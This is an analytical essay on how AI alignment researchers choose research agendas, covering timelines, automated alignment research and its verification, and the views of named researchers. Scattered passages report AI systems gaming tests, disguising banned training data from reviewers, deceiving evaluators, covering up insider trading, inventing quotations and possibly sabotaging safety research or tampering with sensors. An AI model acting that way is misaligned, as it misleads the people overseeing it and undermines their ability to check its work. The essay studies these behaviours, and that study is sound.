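That decade is over, and his own median of 2038 is only 12 years away. The reasoning in his 2014 essay implies that much more of the effort should now go into direct research. He thinks governments and academics should do more to prepare for AI arriving early, but he warns in his 2026 essay that people already working on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more, such as foundational research, doctorates, training students and founding new fields.

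Ord illustrates this with a book, which he thinks takes about five years from planning to real influence. He gives a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives first, so the book keeps 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next best. He also notes that the field is smaller now than it will be later, which is a reason to favour direct work now and sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

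His examples of slow projects that paid off, such as his book *The Precipice* and the growth of AI governance as a field, don't show how often such work fails. The examples of Newton and Darwin have the same weakness.

In an interview with Wiblin in the summer of 2026, Ord kept his median estimate of 2038 but couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he says he thinks people should choose the plan that maximises their impact rather than the one that minimises their regret. A researcher whose five-year project comes too late will regret choosing it, but it may still have been the right choice.

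A long delay should also affect what she works on. Ord points out that there were no large language models nine years ago, and AI may change as much again by 2035. A five-year agenda is useful only if AI arrives late, so it should depend less on the details of today's models than a one-year project does.

### Work that AI will soon do cheaply

A researcher also has to ask whether AI systems will be able to do the same work before anybody needs it. Suppose she can produce a useful dataset in a year, and other researchers will then use it for the five years until dangerous AI arrives. If an AI system could produce the same dataset cheaply three years from now, her work gives them only two extra years of use. If the dataset matters only when dangerous AI arrives, her work adds nothing unless automation comes too late to produce it by then. If she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of that,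 her work keeps 30 per cent of its value.

Comparative advantage changes for the same reason. Human researchers have limited hours, so when Ada works on theory, she gives up the results she could have produced elsewhere. A company can run another copy of an AI system for the price of the computing power, so people will have an advantage mainly in work that AI does badly, even if they are now very good at something else.

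Two kinds of work are important exceptions. The first is work that other researchers need before they can start, because waiting two years for an AI system to do it would delay them all. The second is work that makes it possible to check what AI systems later produce. This becomes more valuable as automation advances, because there is more to check.

Automation can also make slow agendas more attractive. If AI systems did enough of the routine work to finish the five-year agenda in three years, its value would depend on the chance of having more than three years, which is higher than the chance of having more than five. Automation helps an agenda less if most of the delay comes from training people or persuading institutions.

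### Fixing failures that already have a benchmark

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well AI agents do alignment research when they can measure success. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks.

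Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, got scores on three to five benchmarks, and then tried again. The agents never saw the test questions, and the team kept one more benchmark secret from them. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's result on the secret benchmark.

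For comparison, the team paid 28 researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The researchers averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They produced 30 ideas covering seven failures. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

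However, the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing how those ideas scored, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. A separate test is more useful to someone choosing what to work on. The team started 30 runs from a human idea and 30 from an idea the agents chose themselves, and the two groups did about equally well. An expert's first guess seems to add little if an agent can easily try a hundred others.

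In a test closer to real development, the team had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early Opus 4.8 scored 65 per cent on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The score covers only the ten failures in the study, and Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic.

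On this evidence, researchers who specialise in inventing and tuning fixes for well-measured failures will probably lose their advantage soon. Building benchmarks looks like a better speciality. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the resulting method didn't generalise, so they need people to supply several good and varied measures. Discovering new failures also becomes more valuable, because the agents can't fix a failure that nobody has learned to measure.

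### Questions without a score to improve

The same model did much worse on open-ended questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike the kind it was built for. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on running AI models, and separate credit for GPUs.

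The papers' original authors reviewed both results and rejected them, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. This surprised the team's collaborators, since nine of the 11 who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The original authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own.

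When those hypotheses failed, the agents dropped them after small, weak experiments and settled for less ambitious hypotheses. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after five. Automated reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts and pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both stopped with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

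Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew AI had written the submissions and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. The team repeated one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, but they couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model. They plan to try newer models, which may do better.

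Programming and running experiments therefore look like poor skills for a person to rely on, while knowing when to abandon a direction still looks valuable. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study used benchmarks to decide which ideas to drop, but a human researcher has to use her taste when no such measure exists. This fits Africa's view that judgement is becoming scarcer relative to technical execution, though the two studies also suggest that proposing a sensible first hypothesis is no longer a rare skill.

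### How much research AI already leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published its own estimate of automation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examined Slack messages and other internal records and rated the work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. It found that Claude led 26 per cent of AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area measured.

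These figures are self-reported. They cover AI development as a whole and don't give the share for alignment research. Anthropic acknowledges in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky. Outsiders can't easily check such claims either. METR, an evaluation group, got extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

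If the rise is real, supervising AI is becoming a larger part of a researcher's job. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human code review as the new bottleneck at the company. Suppose people used to spend 80 per cent of a project writing code and running experiments and 20 per cent on judgement and review. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the project takes 28 per cent as long as before, and judgement and review take up about 70 per cent of that time. Halving the time spent on judgement and review would then shorten the project by more than a third, compared with a tenth before automation.

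Most of this supervision is automated. Mint reports that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags roughly 100,000 records of agent activity each week for further automated review and passes about 50 to people. So designing the system that picks those 50 probably matters more than reading them carefully.

### Checking research that people delegate

Delegating research to AI agents is useful only if somebody can tell whether their work is right. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe, even if none of the agents is trying to deceive them.

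Some researchers distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts can agree whether an answer is correct, from "fuzzy" ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. One fuzzy task is deciding what an experiment on today's models implies about a much more capable model, and people may be systematically bad at it. When developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be ones people don't notice. Some may also be unlike human errors. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test what the researchers are looking for.

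Combining correct results is hard too. Suppose five tests each have a 10 per cent chance of passing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five pass it is 1 in 100,000. But if all five rely on an assumption that has a 2 per cent chance of being false, and all would pass the model if the assumption were false, the chance is at least 1 in 50. Agents that share training data and weights are likely to share assumptions, so many studies by such agents may provide less evidence than they seem to. In other sciences, researchers often discover such mistakes when later work fails, but in alignment a developer might release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

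This argument is about future systems, and it doesn't include a measurement of how often automated research misleads people. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research has many of the same problems. The 2026 experiments give the argument some support. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, including by agents that tried to disguise banned training data from the reviewer. None of the 39 produced a method the team reported, but the monitor may have missed other cheating. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in their logs. Their automated reviewers rejected nearly everything, but both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

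A single agenda can include both crisp and fuzzy tasks. A theorist may be able to hand her proofs over to AI sooner than an empirical researcher can hand over the interpretation of results, but the theorist would still have to decide whether her definitions capture what matters. Bowkis and colleagues expect that in the early stages of automation people will set the targets, judge whether results will generalise and decide whether the evidence is good enough.

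They also want more research on training agents to do fuzzy tasks well. One approach is scalable oversight, which can involve, for example, splitting a judgement into parts that people can check. The other is to train agents on tasks people can check and predict how the agents will behave on the rest. Both suit a human researcher now, because people don't yet know how to check automated researchers' judgement and so can't safely leave the work entirely to them.

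## Why researchers with the same aim choose differently

Two researchers can agree about timelines and automation and still choose different agendas. In the marginal-value formula, *w* × *k*/*n* × *f*, a researcher can roughly count the people already on an agenda (*n*) and learn something about her personal fit (*f*) from a few trial projects. But *w*, the chance that the agenda matters, is mostly a guess about AI systems that nobody has built yet.

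In the earlier example, agenda A has a *w* of 0.5 and the much smaller agenda B has a *w* of 0.2. A typical newcomer would add 0.0001 by joining A and 0.0002 by joining B, so she should join B. If she lowers B's *w* to 0.05 and changes nothing else, she would add only 0.00005 by joining B, so she should join A. She would add the same amount to either agenda if B's *w* were 0.1.

### Beliefs that change the answer

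Suppose B is research on AI that learns the way a brain does. Its *w* is the chance that the first dangerous AI will be brain-like, multiplied by the chance that the research matters if so. A researcher who puts the first chance at 0.4 and the second at 0.5 gets a *w* of 0.2. A colleague who agrees on the second but puts the first at only 0.1 gets 0.05 and should work on A instead. If A is about language models, and she expects any dangerous AI that isn't brain-like to be a language model, then her *w* for A should also rise, from 0.5 to 0.75. A is then three times as good as B.

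Beliefs about how hard alignment is can have an even larger effect. Suppose developers will solve alignment whatever a new researcher does if it is easy, only work on A helps if it is moderately hard, and only work on B helps if it is very hard. The table shows the value of one typical researcher according to three people with different beliefs.

| | Easy | Moderately hard | Very hard | Value on A | Value on B |
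|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| Thinks it is nearly solved | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.000018 | 0.00001 |

The optimist and the pessimist value A equally but choose different agendas. The third person would also choose A, but she gets so little from either agenda that she should ask whether to work on alignment at all.

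A researcher can also come to prefer B just by thinking less of A. Suppose the colleague who gives B a *w* of 0.05 still gives A a *w* of 0.5. If she decides that methods for today's models are only half as likely to carry over to dangerous ones as she had thought, her *w* for A falls to 0.25 and the two agendas are equal.

### Planning for the worst case or the typical case

Researchers who plan for the typical case ask how well a method will work on the AI systems they expect, while those who plan for the worst case ask whether it would fail on any plausible system. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, is the best-known advocate of worst-case planning. He proposes a way of training an AI, looks for a believable story in which that training produces a dangerous AI, and changes the proposal until he can no longer find such a story.

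One problem he has approached this way is eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check. An obvious proposal is to train a second system to answer questions about what the first one knows, using questions people can already answer. But the second system could get a perfect score either by reporting what the first system knows or by predicting what a person would believe. These methods give different answers only when the person is wrong, which is when the answer matters most. Someone planning for the typical case might test which method the system usually learns, while someone planning for the worst case rejects the proposal until she has a reason to expect the system to report what the first one knows.

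There are good reasons to plan for the worst case. If a safeguard fails on one input in a million, a system that handles a million unrelated inputs has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure. Failure is much more likely if a hostile AI can search for the bad input. Worst-case planning also needs less forecasting, and a researcher can find a counterexample on paper in an afternoon, long before anyone could run the experiment.

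The main drawback of planning for the worst case is that a researcher may reject methods that would have been good enough, and spend years looking for one that doesn't exist. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how often ordinary methods would work. Suppose they would work in 70 per cent of plausible cases, and a worst-case agenda has a 5 per cent chance of finding a method that works in all of them. The agenda then adds 0.05 × 0.3, or 0.015, to the chance of a good outcome. If ordinary methods would work in 95 per cent of cases, it adds only 0.0025, a sixth as much. A researcher can therefore plan for the worst case without thinking it likely, but she has more reason to do so the more often she expects ordinary methods to fail.

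### Brain-like AI or extended language models

Steven Byrnes doesn't expect language models to become AGI. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, he attributes human intelligence mainly to one large learning algorithm centred on the cortex. He thinks this algorithm is more powerful than a language model, and that someone will eventually reverse-engineer it or invent something similar. The developers of such an AI would have to write a reward function, the code that scores how well the AI is doing. While the AI was weak, they could try obvious reward functions and switch it off when it misbehaved. Once it was too capable for that, they would need a better reward function, and Byrnes wants them to find one in the published literature.

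He gives two reasons for not working on language models. His "diplomatic" answer is that nobody knows what form AGI will take, so the field should prepare for several, and far fewer people are preparing for brain-like AI. His undiplomatic answer is that language models will probably plateau before they reach AGI. A researcher needs much less confidence to act on the diplomatic answer. In the first example above, if A's value stays fixed, B is the better choice for anyone who thinks brain-like AI has more than a 20 per cent chance.

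Continued progress in language models should therefore weaken the undiplomatic answer more than the diplomatic one. Byrnes conceded at the end of 2025 that the plateau hadn't arrived. In March 2026, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* still described capabilities as improving exponentially.

In 2025, Byrnes also changed his focus within his agenda, from studying neuroscience to using what he knew to solve the alignment problem. He had just published a sketch of how human social instincts might work in the brain, after several years' study, and felt that more neuroscience would bring diminishing returns. He switched because he thinks alignment is where the value is, though he compares working on it to wading through waist-deep mud and found neuroscience easier and more satisfying. Neuroscience had plenty of experimental evidence and each question certainly had an answer, whereas brain-like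 AGI doesn't exist yet and its alignment problem may have no solution.

After a year he has two rough plans and doesn't much like either. One is to give an AI desires that people approve of, but these may not survive as it keeps learning and its concepts change. The other is to put something like human social instincts into the reward function. He worries that those instincts only have good effects in an agent that runs at human speed, in a society where no one is much more powerful than everyone else. His plan for 2026 is to make progress towards a solution or a proof that none exists. He has also asked anyone who thinks he should spend his time differently to explain why.

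Seth Herd, a colleague of Byrnes, spent 23 years in a laboratory that built neural-network models of the brain. He puts the chance that the first AI capable of taking over will be an extended language model at between 50 and 90 per cent. He expects developers to add human abilities that language models lack, such as lasting memory, planning and noticing their own mistakes. He tries to predict these systems in enough detail to see how their alignment might fail, so that developers can prepare fixes that take little enough effort to use in a hurry. For example, a model that keeps learning after release might come to interpret its goals differently from the version its developers tested.

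Herd sees this as a third option between studying current models and developing a theory of agents in general. It depends on his forecasts being fairly accurate, and so far their accuracy has been mixed. In 2023 he expected software built around language models to turn them into useful agents soon. He now says he was largely wrong about the speed and order of events, but right that models would come to rely on step-by-step reasoning.

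Byrnes and Herd both draw on neuroscience, have support from the Astera Institute, and worry about AI taking control. Herd even finds Byrnes's scenario plausible. They choose different work mainly because they disagree about which kind of AI will come first.

### An engineering problem or a missing theory

Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a scale of how hard alignment might be, with five marks: trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo programme, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is the unsolved mathematical question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* calls alignment's position on this scale a major crux, and tries to estimate it by comparing the work that went into each problem.

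| Problem | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe, 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P versus NP, so far | 3,000–6,000 |
| Alignment, so far | 3,600–27,000 |

These figures are very rough, because most came from AI models that disagreed a good deal about alignment. The essay concludes that alignment is probably harder than steam-engine safety and easier than Apollo, and is perhaps 10 to 20 per cent done. Its author has become more optimistic over the past five years, mainly because of how language models turned out and how well people have managed to align them.

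Olah's scale ranks P versus NP as harder than Apollo, although far less work has gone into it. According to the essay, this is because the scale beyond Apollo measures how much a problem depends on a new idea that money and extra staff can't reliably produce, rather than the amount of work. Someone who places alignment in that range usually believes that most current work won't help with superintelligence, and that success requires some abstract advance that only a few people are working on or could work on. The essay's examples include agent foundations and infra-Bayesianism.

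Vanessa Kosoy plans to derive training requirements from a mathematical theory of agents. This plan is easiest to justify for someone who believes methods that work on one generation of models can fail without warning on a much stronger one, and that only a theory could reveal this in advance. A researcher who expects failures to appear gradually, while people can still correct them, has less need of the theory and less reason to wait for it.

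The essay casts doubt on the second belief. In most fields, people make things safe by adding precautions and patching the gaps, and a single hard discovery is rarely enough, though cryptography is an exception. The essay allows that a science may be missing, as thermodynamics was when steam engines were first built, and that this is most likely in controlling things much smarter than people.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that long specialised in mathematical approaches to alignment, expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new domains but its alignment doesn't. He reviewed a series of other people's plans and asked whether each would still work afterwards. He thinks training an AI to be truthful wouldn't, because he sees no reason for truthfulness to survive the turn better than any other trait. The second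 system in the latent-knowledge proposal might lose track of the first one's concepts just when it mattered. Interpretability would have to work on the difficult concepts of a far more capable mind, and then give people enough understanding to redirect it.

Soares judged John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions less harshly. If the useful ways of dividing up the world are objective facts, people might be able to recognise an AI's concepts even after its thinking had changed completely. Soares doubted the premise, but thought the plan would address the hard problem if it succeeded.

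Soares warned that he had probably misunderstood some of the plans, which he presented as dialogues with imaginary versions of their supporters. More importantly, his ranking depends almost entirely on his expecting the sharp left turn. One of the imaginary supporters replies that every step of training could make an AI both more capable and better aligned. Someone who finds that more likely than the sharp left turn has no reason to rank the plans as Soares does.

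### Leike and Hubinger

Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, wants researchers to keep improving the alignment of each new model until one can do alignment research itself. In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, he says he had been getting nervous a year earlier because models trained heavily by reinforcement learning were cheating on programming tests and deceiving evaluators. He wrote an internal memo about it, which he says "didn't age well".

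Leike's main evidence comes from automated audits, in which one AI system puts a model in tempting situations and another judges its behaviour. Over six months in 2025, successive Claude models did much better in these audits, and models from OpenAI and Google improved too. Simple measures had large effects. Harmful behaviour by models acting as agents fell to almost zero, and stayed there, after Leike's colleagues added some training data aimed at it. Such results can look too good if models recognise that they are being tested, but Leike thinks this played a fairly small part. For Opus 4.5, his colleagues removed a dataset that had made the model much better at recognising tests, and the final model was less aware of tests and also less misaligned.

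Leike doesn't think this solves the hard part. People can still read and understand what current models produce, and many current methods will stop working properly when people can't. His team spent much of 2025 on supervising hard "fuzzy" tasks and made little progress. But he thinks people don't have to align superintelligence directly. They need a system that matches them at alignment research and that they trust to do it, and it would still be close enough to human level for them to check. A reader objected, much as Bowkis and colleagues did, that copies of one model would make the same mistakes.

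Evan Hubinger leads alignment stress-testing at the same company and also thinks most current models are pretty well aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he adapted from an internal document in late 2025, he argues that this tells him little about the dangers he cares about most. At the beginning of 2024 he had given probabilities that each of three dangers would be catastrophic:

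- Training a model to predict text produces a misaligned agent without any further training (5–10 per cent).
- Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned persona, one of the many characters a model can imitate (10–15 per cent).
- Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, produces an agent that seeks power and hides its goals (20–25 per cent).

Two years later he had lowered his estimate for the first to 1–5 per cent, because much larger models still showed no sign of it. The second had appeared, but in an easy form, because the misaligned personas so far had been obvious and often wrote their bad intentions in their reasoning. The third had barely had a chance to appear, because developers hadn't yet done much training of that kind.

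Hubinger agrees that handing work to automated researchers is a very good plan, but he doesn't want people to leave the hard problems until then. People may still have to do much of the work when the hard problems arrive, and aligning the automated researchers may require solving some of them. People who haven't worked on those problems won't know what to ask for or how to judge the results. A race between developers might also leave too little time at the end.

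Hubinger therefore favours work on current models that tries to reproduce the hard problems early. He next wants to use model organisms, which are deliberately misaligned models, to study the danger from long tasks. He wants to use interpretability to keep getting feedback when a model's behaviour is no longer a reliable guide. He and Leike both experiment on current models, but Leike puts more weight on what has already been fixed, and Hubinger on what hasn't yet been tested.

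The table compares the seven researchers. The last column is inferred from their reasons and isn't a list of conditions they have announced.

| Researcher | Threat model | Chosen work | Main reason | What should change their mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Brain-like AI that learns from reward | Reward functions and human social instincts | Language models may plateau, and few people are preparing for the alternative | Language models become AGI without a new learning algorithm |
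| Herd | Language models with added memory and planning | Predicting how the first such systems will fail | Accurate predictions allow cheap, early fixes | A different kind of AI becomes dangerous first |
| Christiano | Any plausible AI that could deceive its overseers | Methods with no believable failure story | Tests can miss rare or deliberate failures | A proof that no such method exists, or ordinary methods that keep working on far stronger systems |
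| Wentworth | AI whose goals people can't locate or choose | Theory of natural abstractions | People need to find concepts in an AI before they can aim it at them | Capable AI systems form concepts that don't match people's or each other's |
| Kosoy | Agents trained without any guarantee of alignment | Mathematical theory of learning agents | Success on weak systems may not carry over | Developers reliably predict how stronger systems behave without such a theory |
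| Leike | AI too capable for people to check | Aligning each new model, then automating the research | Simple fixes have worked, and change looks gradual | A sudden jump in ability, or automated research that nobody can verify |
| Hubinger | Agents trained on long real-world tasks | Reproducing the hard problems in current models | Evidence so far covers only the easy versions | Models stay aligned after heavy training on such tasks |

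Byrnes says that practically everyone in the field, himself included, thinks many other people's projects would make things worse if they succeeded. If a researcher believes this about an agenda, the fact that few people work on it is no reason to join, because one more person would do more harm there than on a crowded agenda.

### Researchers who became more optimistic

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the safety groups FAR.AI and Redwood Research, left his AI safety job in December 2025. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work because he thought current strategies would be enough. He had argued in *Alignment will happen by default; what’s next?* that developers kept applying more reinforcement learning, which on the classic account of the risk should have produced ruthless optimisers, but the models mostly got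 better at doing what their developers wanted.

One of his examples was an experiment by Apollo Research in which a model acting as a stock trader used inside information and then covered it up. He thought the model had guessed that its managers wanted this. When the instructions strongly discouraged the behaviour, it almost disappeared. In another experiment, by Cundy and Gleave, training a model against a lie detector reduced the model's rate of lying from 25 to 5 per cent.

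Readers of the essay disagreed even about what the models were doing. One said that models lied to them every day, for example when ChatGPT invented quotations from a PDF it couldn't read. Another thought this was just hallucination, and that a model which fills a gap with plausible text will naturally produce what the user hoped for. Garriga-Alonso tried the same file and got a quotation that the model hadn't read in it. He called this a reliability problem, but counted it as slight evidence against his view. Another reader pointed out that Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible programming tasks 35 per cent of the time, even when instructed to say that they were impossible.

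In a debate with Hubinger, Garriga-Alonso also argued that each aligned model can help people align the next, which is only slightly smarter, so nobody has to solve the problem for superintelligence in one go. Hubinger agreed that this was the main hope but worried that the gap between successive models would grow. He also pointed out that a misaligned model that can't take over can still sabotage safety research if people use it for that work, or align its successor to itself. Another commenter questioned whether the gap was growing at all, since the answer depends on the units used. The length of task that models can complete has grown exponentially, but its logarithm has grown at a steady rate.

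Unusually, Garriga-Alonso then named claims that would count against his view if they proved false. He expects that each new model will take less human effort to align than the last, that values won't drift from one model to the next, and that the steps between models won't keep getting bigger. He also expects that a model that seems aligned won't falsify safety research without leaving signs in its reasoning.

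Garriga-Alonso told Hubinger that Anthropic's researchers should carry on, and that the field would be in terrible shape if everybody quit. But he thought enough people were already doing this work that one more would add little. His list of what to do next included animal suffering, the welfare of digital minds, bioterrorism and preventing anyone from gaining permanent absolute power. As a mentor for MATS, he now favours technology that helps people and AI systems cooperate, such as ways to verify what a data centre is being used for. He still takes on projects about aligning future models, especially models that stay good as they direct their own learning.

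In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the British research agency ARIA, cut his estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, even if alignment research makes no further progress, from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. Transformer reports that he found current models more aligned than he had anticipated and is optimistic about using AI systems to oversee smarter ones. If the value of an alignment researcher's work is proportional to the remaining risk, this change makes it about a seventh as valuable. Taken alone, the change reduces the value of every alignment agenda equally, so it matters more for whether to work on alignment than for which agenda to choose.

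Others think these changes of mind go too far. In *Will we get alignment by default?*, a debate with Garriga-Alonso, a critic called Simon argues that people may get only one chance and that current methods are too weak to scale. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, but that a lot would break down once models were far beyond human ability. Leike and Hubinger say much the same. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* argues that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not quickly enough to keep up with the rising stakes.

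Greenblatt has also written that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7 per cent, given political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety. That figure is within Dalrymple's new range, but Dalrymple expects the risk to be that low even without further alignment progress, whereas Greenblatt thinks it would take a great deal of effort. Someone who agrees with Greenblatt therefore has a much stronger reason to join the field. To judge whether more work is worthwhile, people need to estimate how much it would reduce the risk, as well as how large the risk is.

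### AE Studio's survey

Personality and moral values, as well as beliefs, might separate these researchers. Around early 2024, AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers about their personalities, moral values and views on the field. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, by Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, reports answers from about 125 people. Nearly all were recruited through a post on LessWrong, so people who don't read the site were probably underrepresented. Most respondents were under 30, men outnumbered women by about nine to one, and 18 per cent helped to lead an organisation.

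The respondents were most enthusiastic about interpretability and evaluations (tests of what a model can or will do), followed by practical ways of correcting models, then having AI solve alignment, and finally theory. They generally didn't think that the field was on track to solve alignment, or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. These answers are now mainly of historical interest. Having AI do alignment research ranked low then, but two years later both Leike and Hubinger endorsed it.

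Respondents were good at predicting which approaches their colleagues favoured, so a theorist at the time probably knew she was in a minority. They were worse at predicting their colleagues' timelines. Most didn't expect AGI within five years but thought the community did. Anyone who chose a fast project because of that supposed consensus was relying on a view most of her colleagues didn't hold.

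Compared with the general population, respondents were more extraverted, conscientious, neurotic and open to new experience. A simple machine-learning model could predict their positions on alignment questions better than chance from their personality and moral values. How much they valued liberty best predicted their support for pausing or slowing AI development, and their level of self-control best predicted their support for work on controlling AI.

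This is weak evidence that temperament determines what people work on. The survey measured opinions about approaches, and a trait can predict an opinion without causing it. The reported links include a correlation of 0.19 between preferring money sooner to more money later and favouring theory, which accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in support for theory. With so many traits and opinions to compare, a few links of that size would appear by chance. Berg and colleagues call the survey exploratory and want others to replicate it. AE Studio, which works on neglected approaches, also had an interest in one of the survey's conclusions, that the field should pursue such approaches.

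### Which disagreements evidence can settle

Hubinger and Garriga-Alonso both thought well of current models, but they disagreed about what this implied for future ones. Suppose one researcher thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that alignment is hard, and another thinks 20 per cent. They then see a year of well-behaved models, which both consider four times as likely if alignment is easy than if it is hard. The first researcher's estimate falls to 50 per cent and the second's to about 6. The gap shrinks from 60 points to 44, and a second such year would reduce it to about 18.

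But the first researcher may think that models at this level would behave well even if alignment is hard. She then stays at 80 per cent while the second falls to 6, so the gap grows to 74 points even though neither has made a mistake in updating. To learn anything from each other's predictions, they have to say in advance how likely a given result would be under each view, as Garriga-Alonso began to do with his list.

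Disagreements about the near future should shrink most, because each new generation of models provides evidence about whether language models are reaching a plateau and whether last year's methods still work. Hubinger's third danger will also become easier to test if, as he expects, developers train models on longer tasks. But evidence about systems far more capable than people may not arrive until those systems exist, when it is too late to spend five years on a different agenda. Rare failures are also hard to rule out at any stage.

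Differences in skill should persist, and practice usually widens them. Ada and Ben could agree about everything and still do different work because their skills differ, which is fine in itself. Skills become a problem when they influence beliefs. A researcher who knows neuroscience, for example, may find brain-like AI more plausible than she otherwise would. Herd's example suggests that researchers can resist this influence.

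Experiments on language models can't settle differences in values. If two people become convinced that alignment is nearly solved, one may turn to animal suffering and the other to preventing dictatorship, and both may be reasoning correctly from what they care about. Such differences could become more visible as people agree about the technical risk. While alignment seems to be the main obstacle to any good future, people with very different values have the same reason to work on it.

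Better evidence won't remove differences in temperament either, but researchers can limit their effect. Someone who hates waiting for results is less suited to slow agendas, but that is no reason for her to think they are less likely to matter. Byrnes, for example, left the neuroscience he enjoyed for work he thought more important.

Two researchers who disagree can find out which kind of difference they have by exchanging estimates. Each redoes her calculation using the other's *w* for each agenda and her own figures for fit. If both would then switch agendas, they disagree about AI and should look for evidence that bears on that disagreement. If neither would switch, arguing more about threat models probably won't change what they do.

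## How funding, jobs and visible results steer the choice

Beliefs, skills and values help explain why researchers start on different agendas. Whether they are still working on those agendas three years later also depends on whether they keep getting paid, and funders and employers mostly judge people by what they have produced.

Suppose 100 newcomers start on a hard problem and 100 on an easier one. Within a year, 10 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second have visible results, and funders support only those people for another year. That leaves 10 people on the hard problem and 60 on the easier one. If success is pure luck, a second round leaves 1 and 36. If it depends entirely on lasting differences between people, the same people succeed again and the numbers stay at 10 and 60. The hard problem's share of researchers falls from half to between 3 and 14 per cent, although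 nobody decided that it was less important.

### Wentworth's postmortem

John Wentworth's December 2024 postmortem, *The Field of AI Alignment*, uses this kind of selection to explain what most of the field works on. Wentworth imagines two computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, who each get a training place or a short grant. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, learns why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets some small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Bob's results are easy to see, but it is very hard to measure whether his work makes people safer. Wentworth calls this streetlighting, after the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there.

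Wentworth also sees individual newcomers drift towards easy problems, which he attributes to "flinching away" from hard ones. His third character, Carol, notices that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In extreme cases nobody could then detect a failure, let alone correct it. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to begin and turns back to something easier. She may justify this afterwards by adding an assumption that removes the difficulty, or by saying that near-term AI systems will handle the rest. But Wentworth thinks that most often she never asks whether the easier problem helps, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

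He applies the selection model to companies as well. An imaginary chief executive wants to build AGI first but needs a safety strategy, so he consults two respected thinkers. One believes that alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing to AGI. The other's view could, on a generous reading, make racing acceptable. The chief executive adopts the second view, and the version that spreads through his company is friendlier to racing than the original. His safety staff then choose their projects based on a view of the problem that he adopted partly because it let him keep racing.

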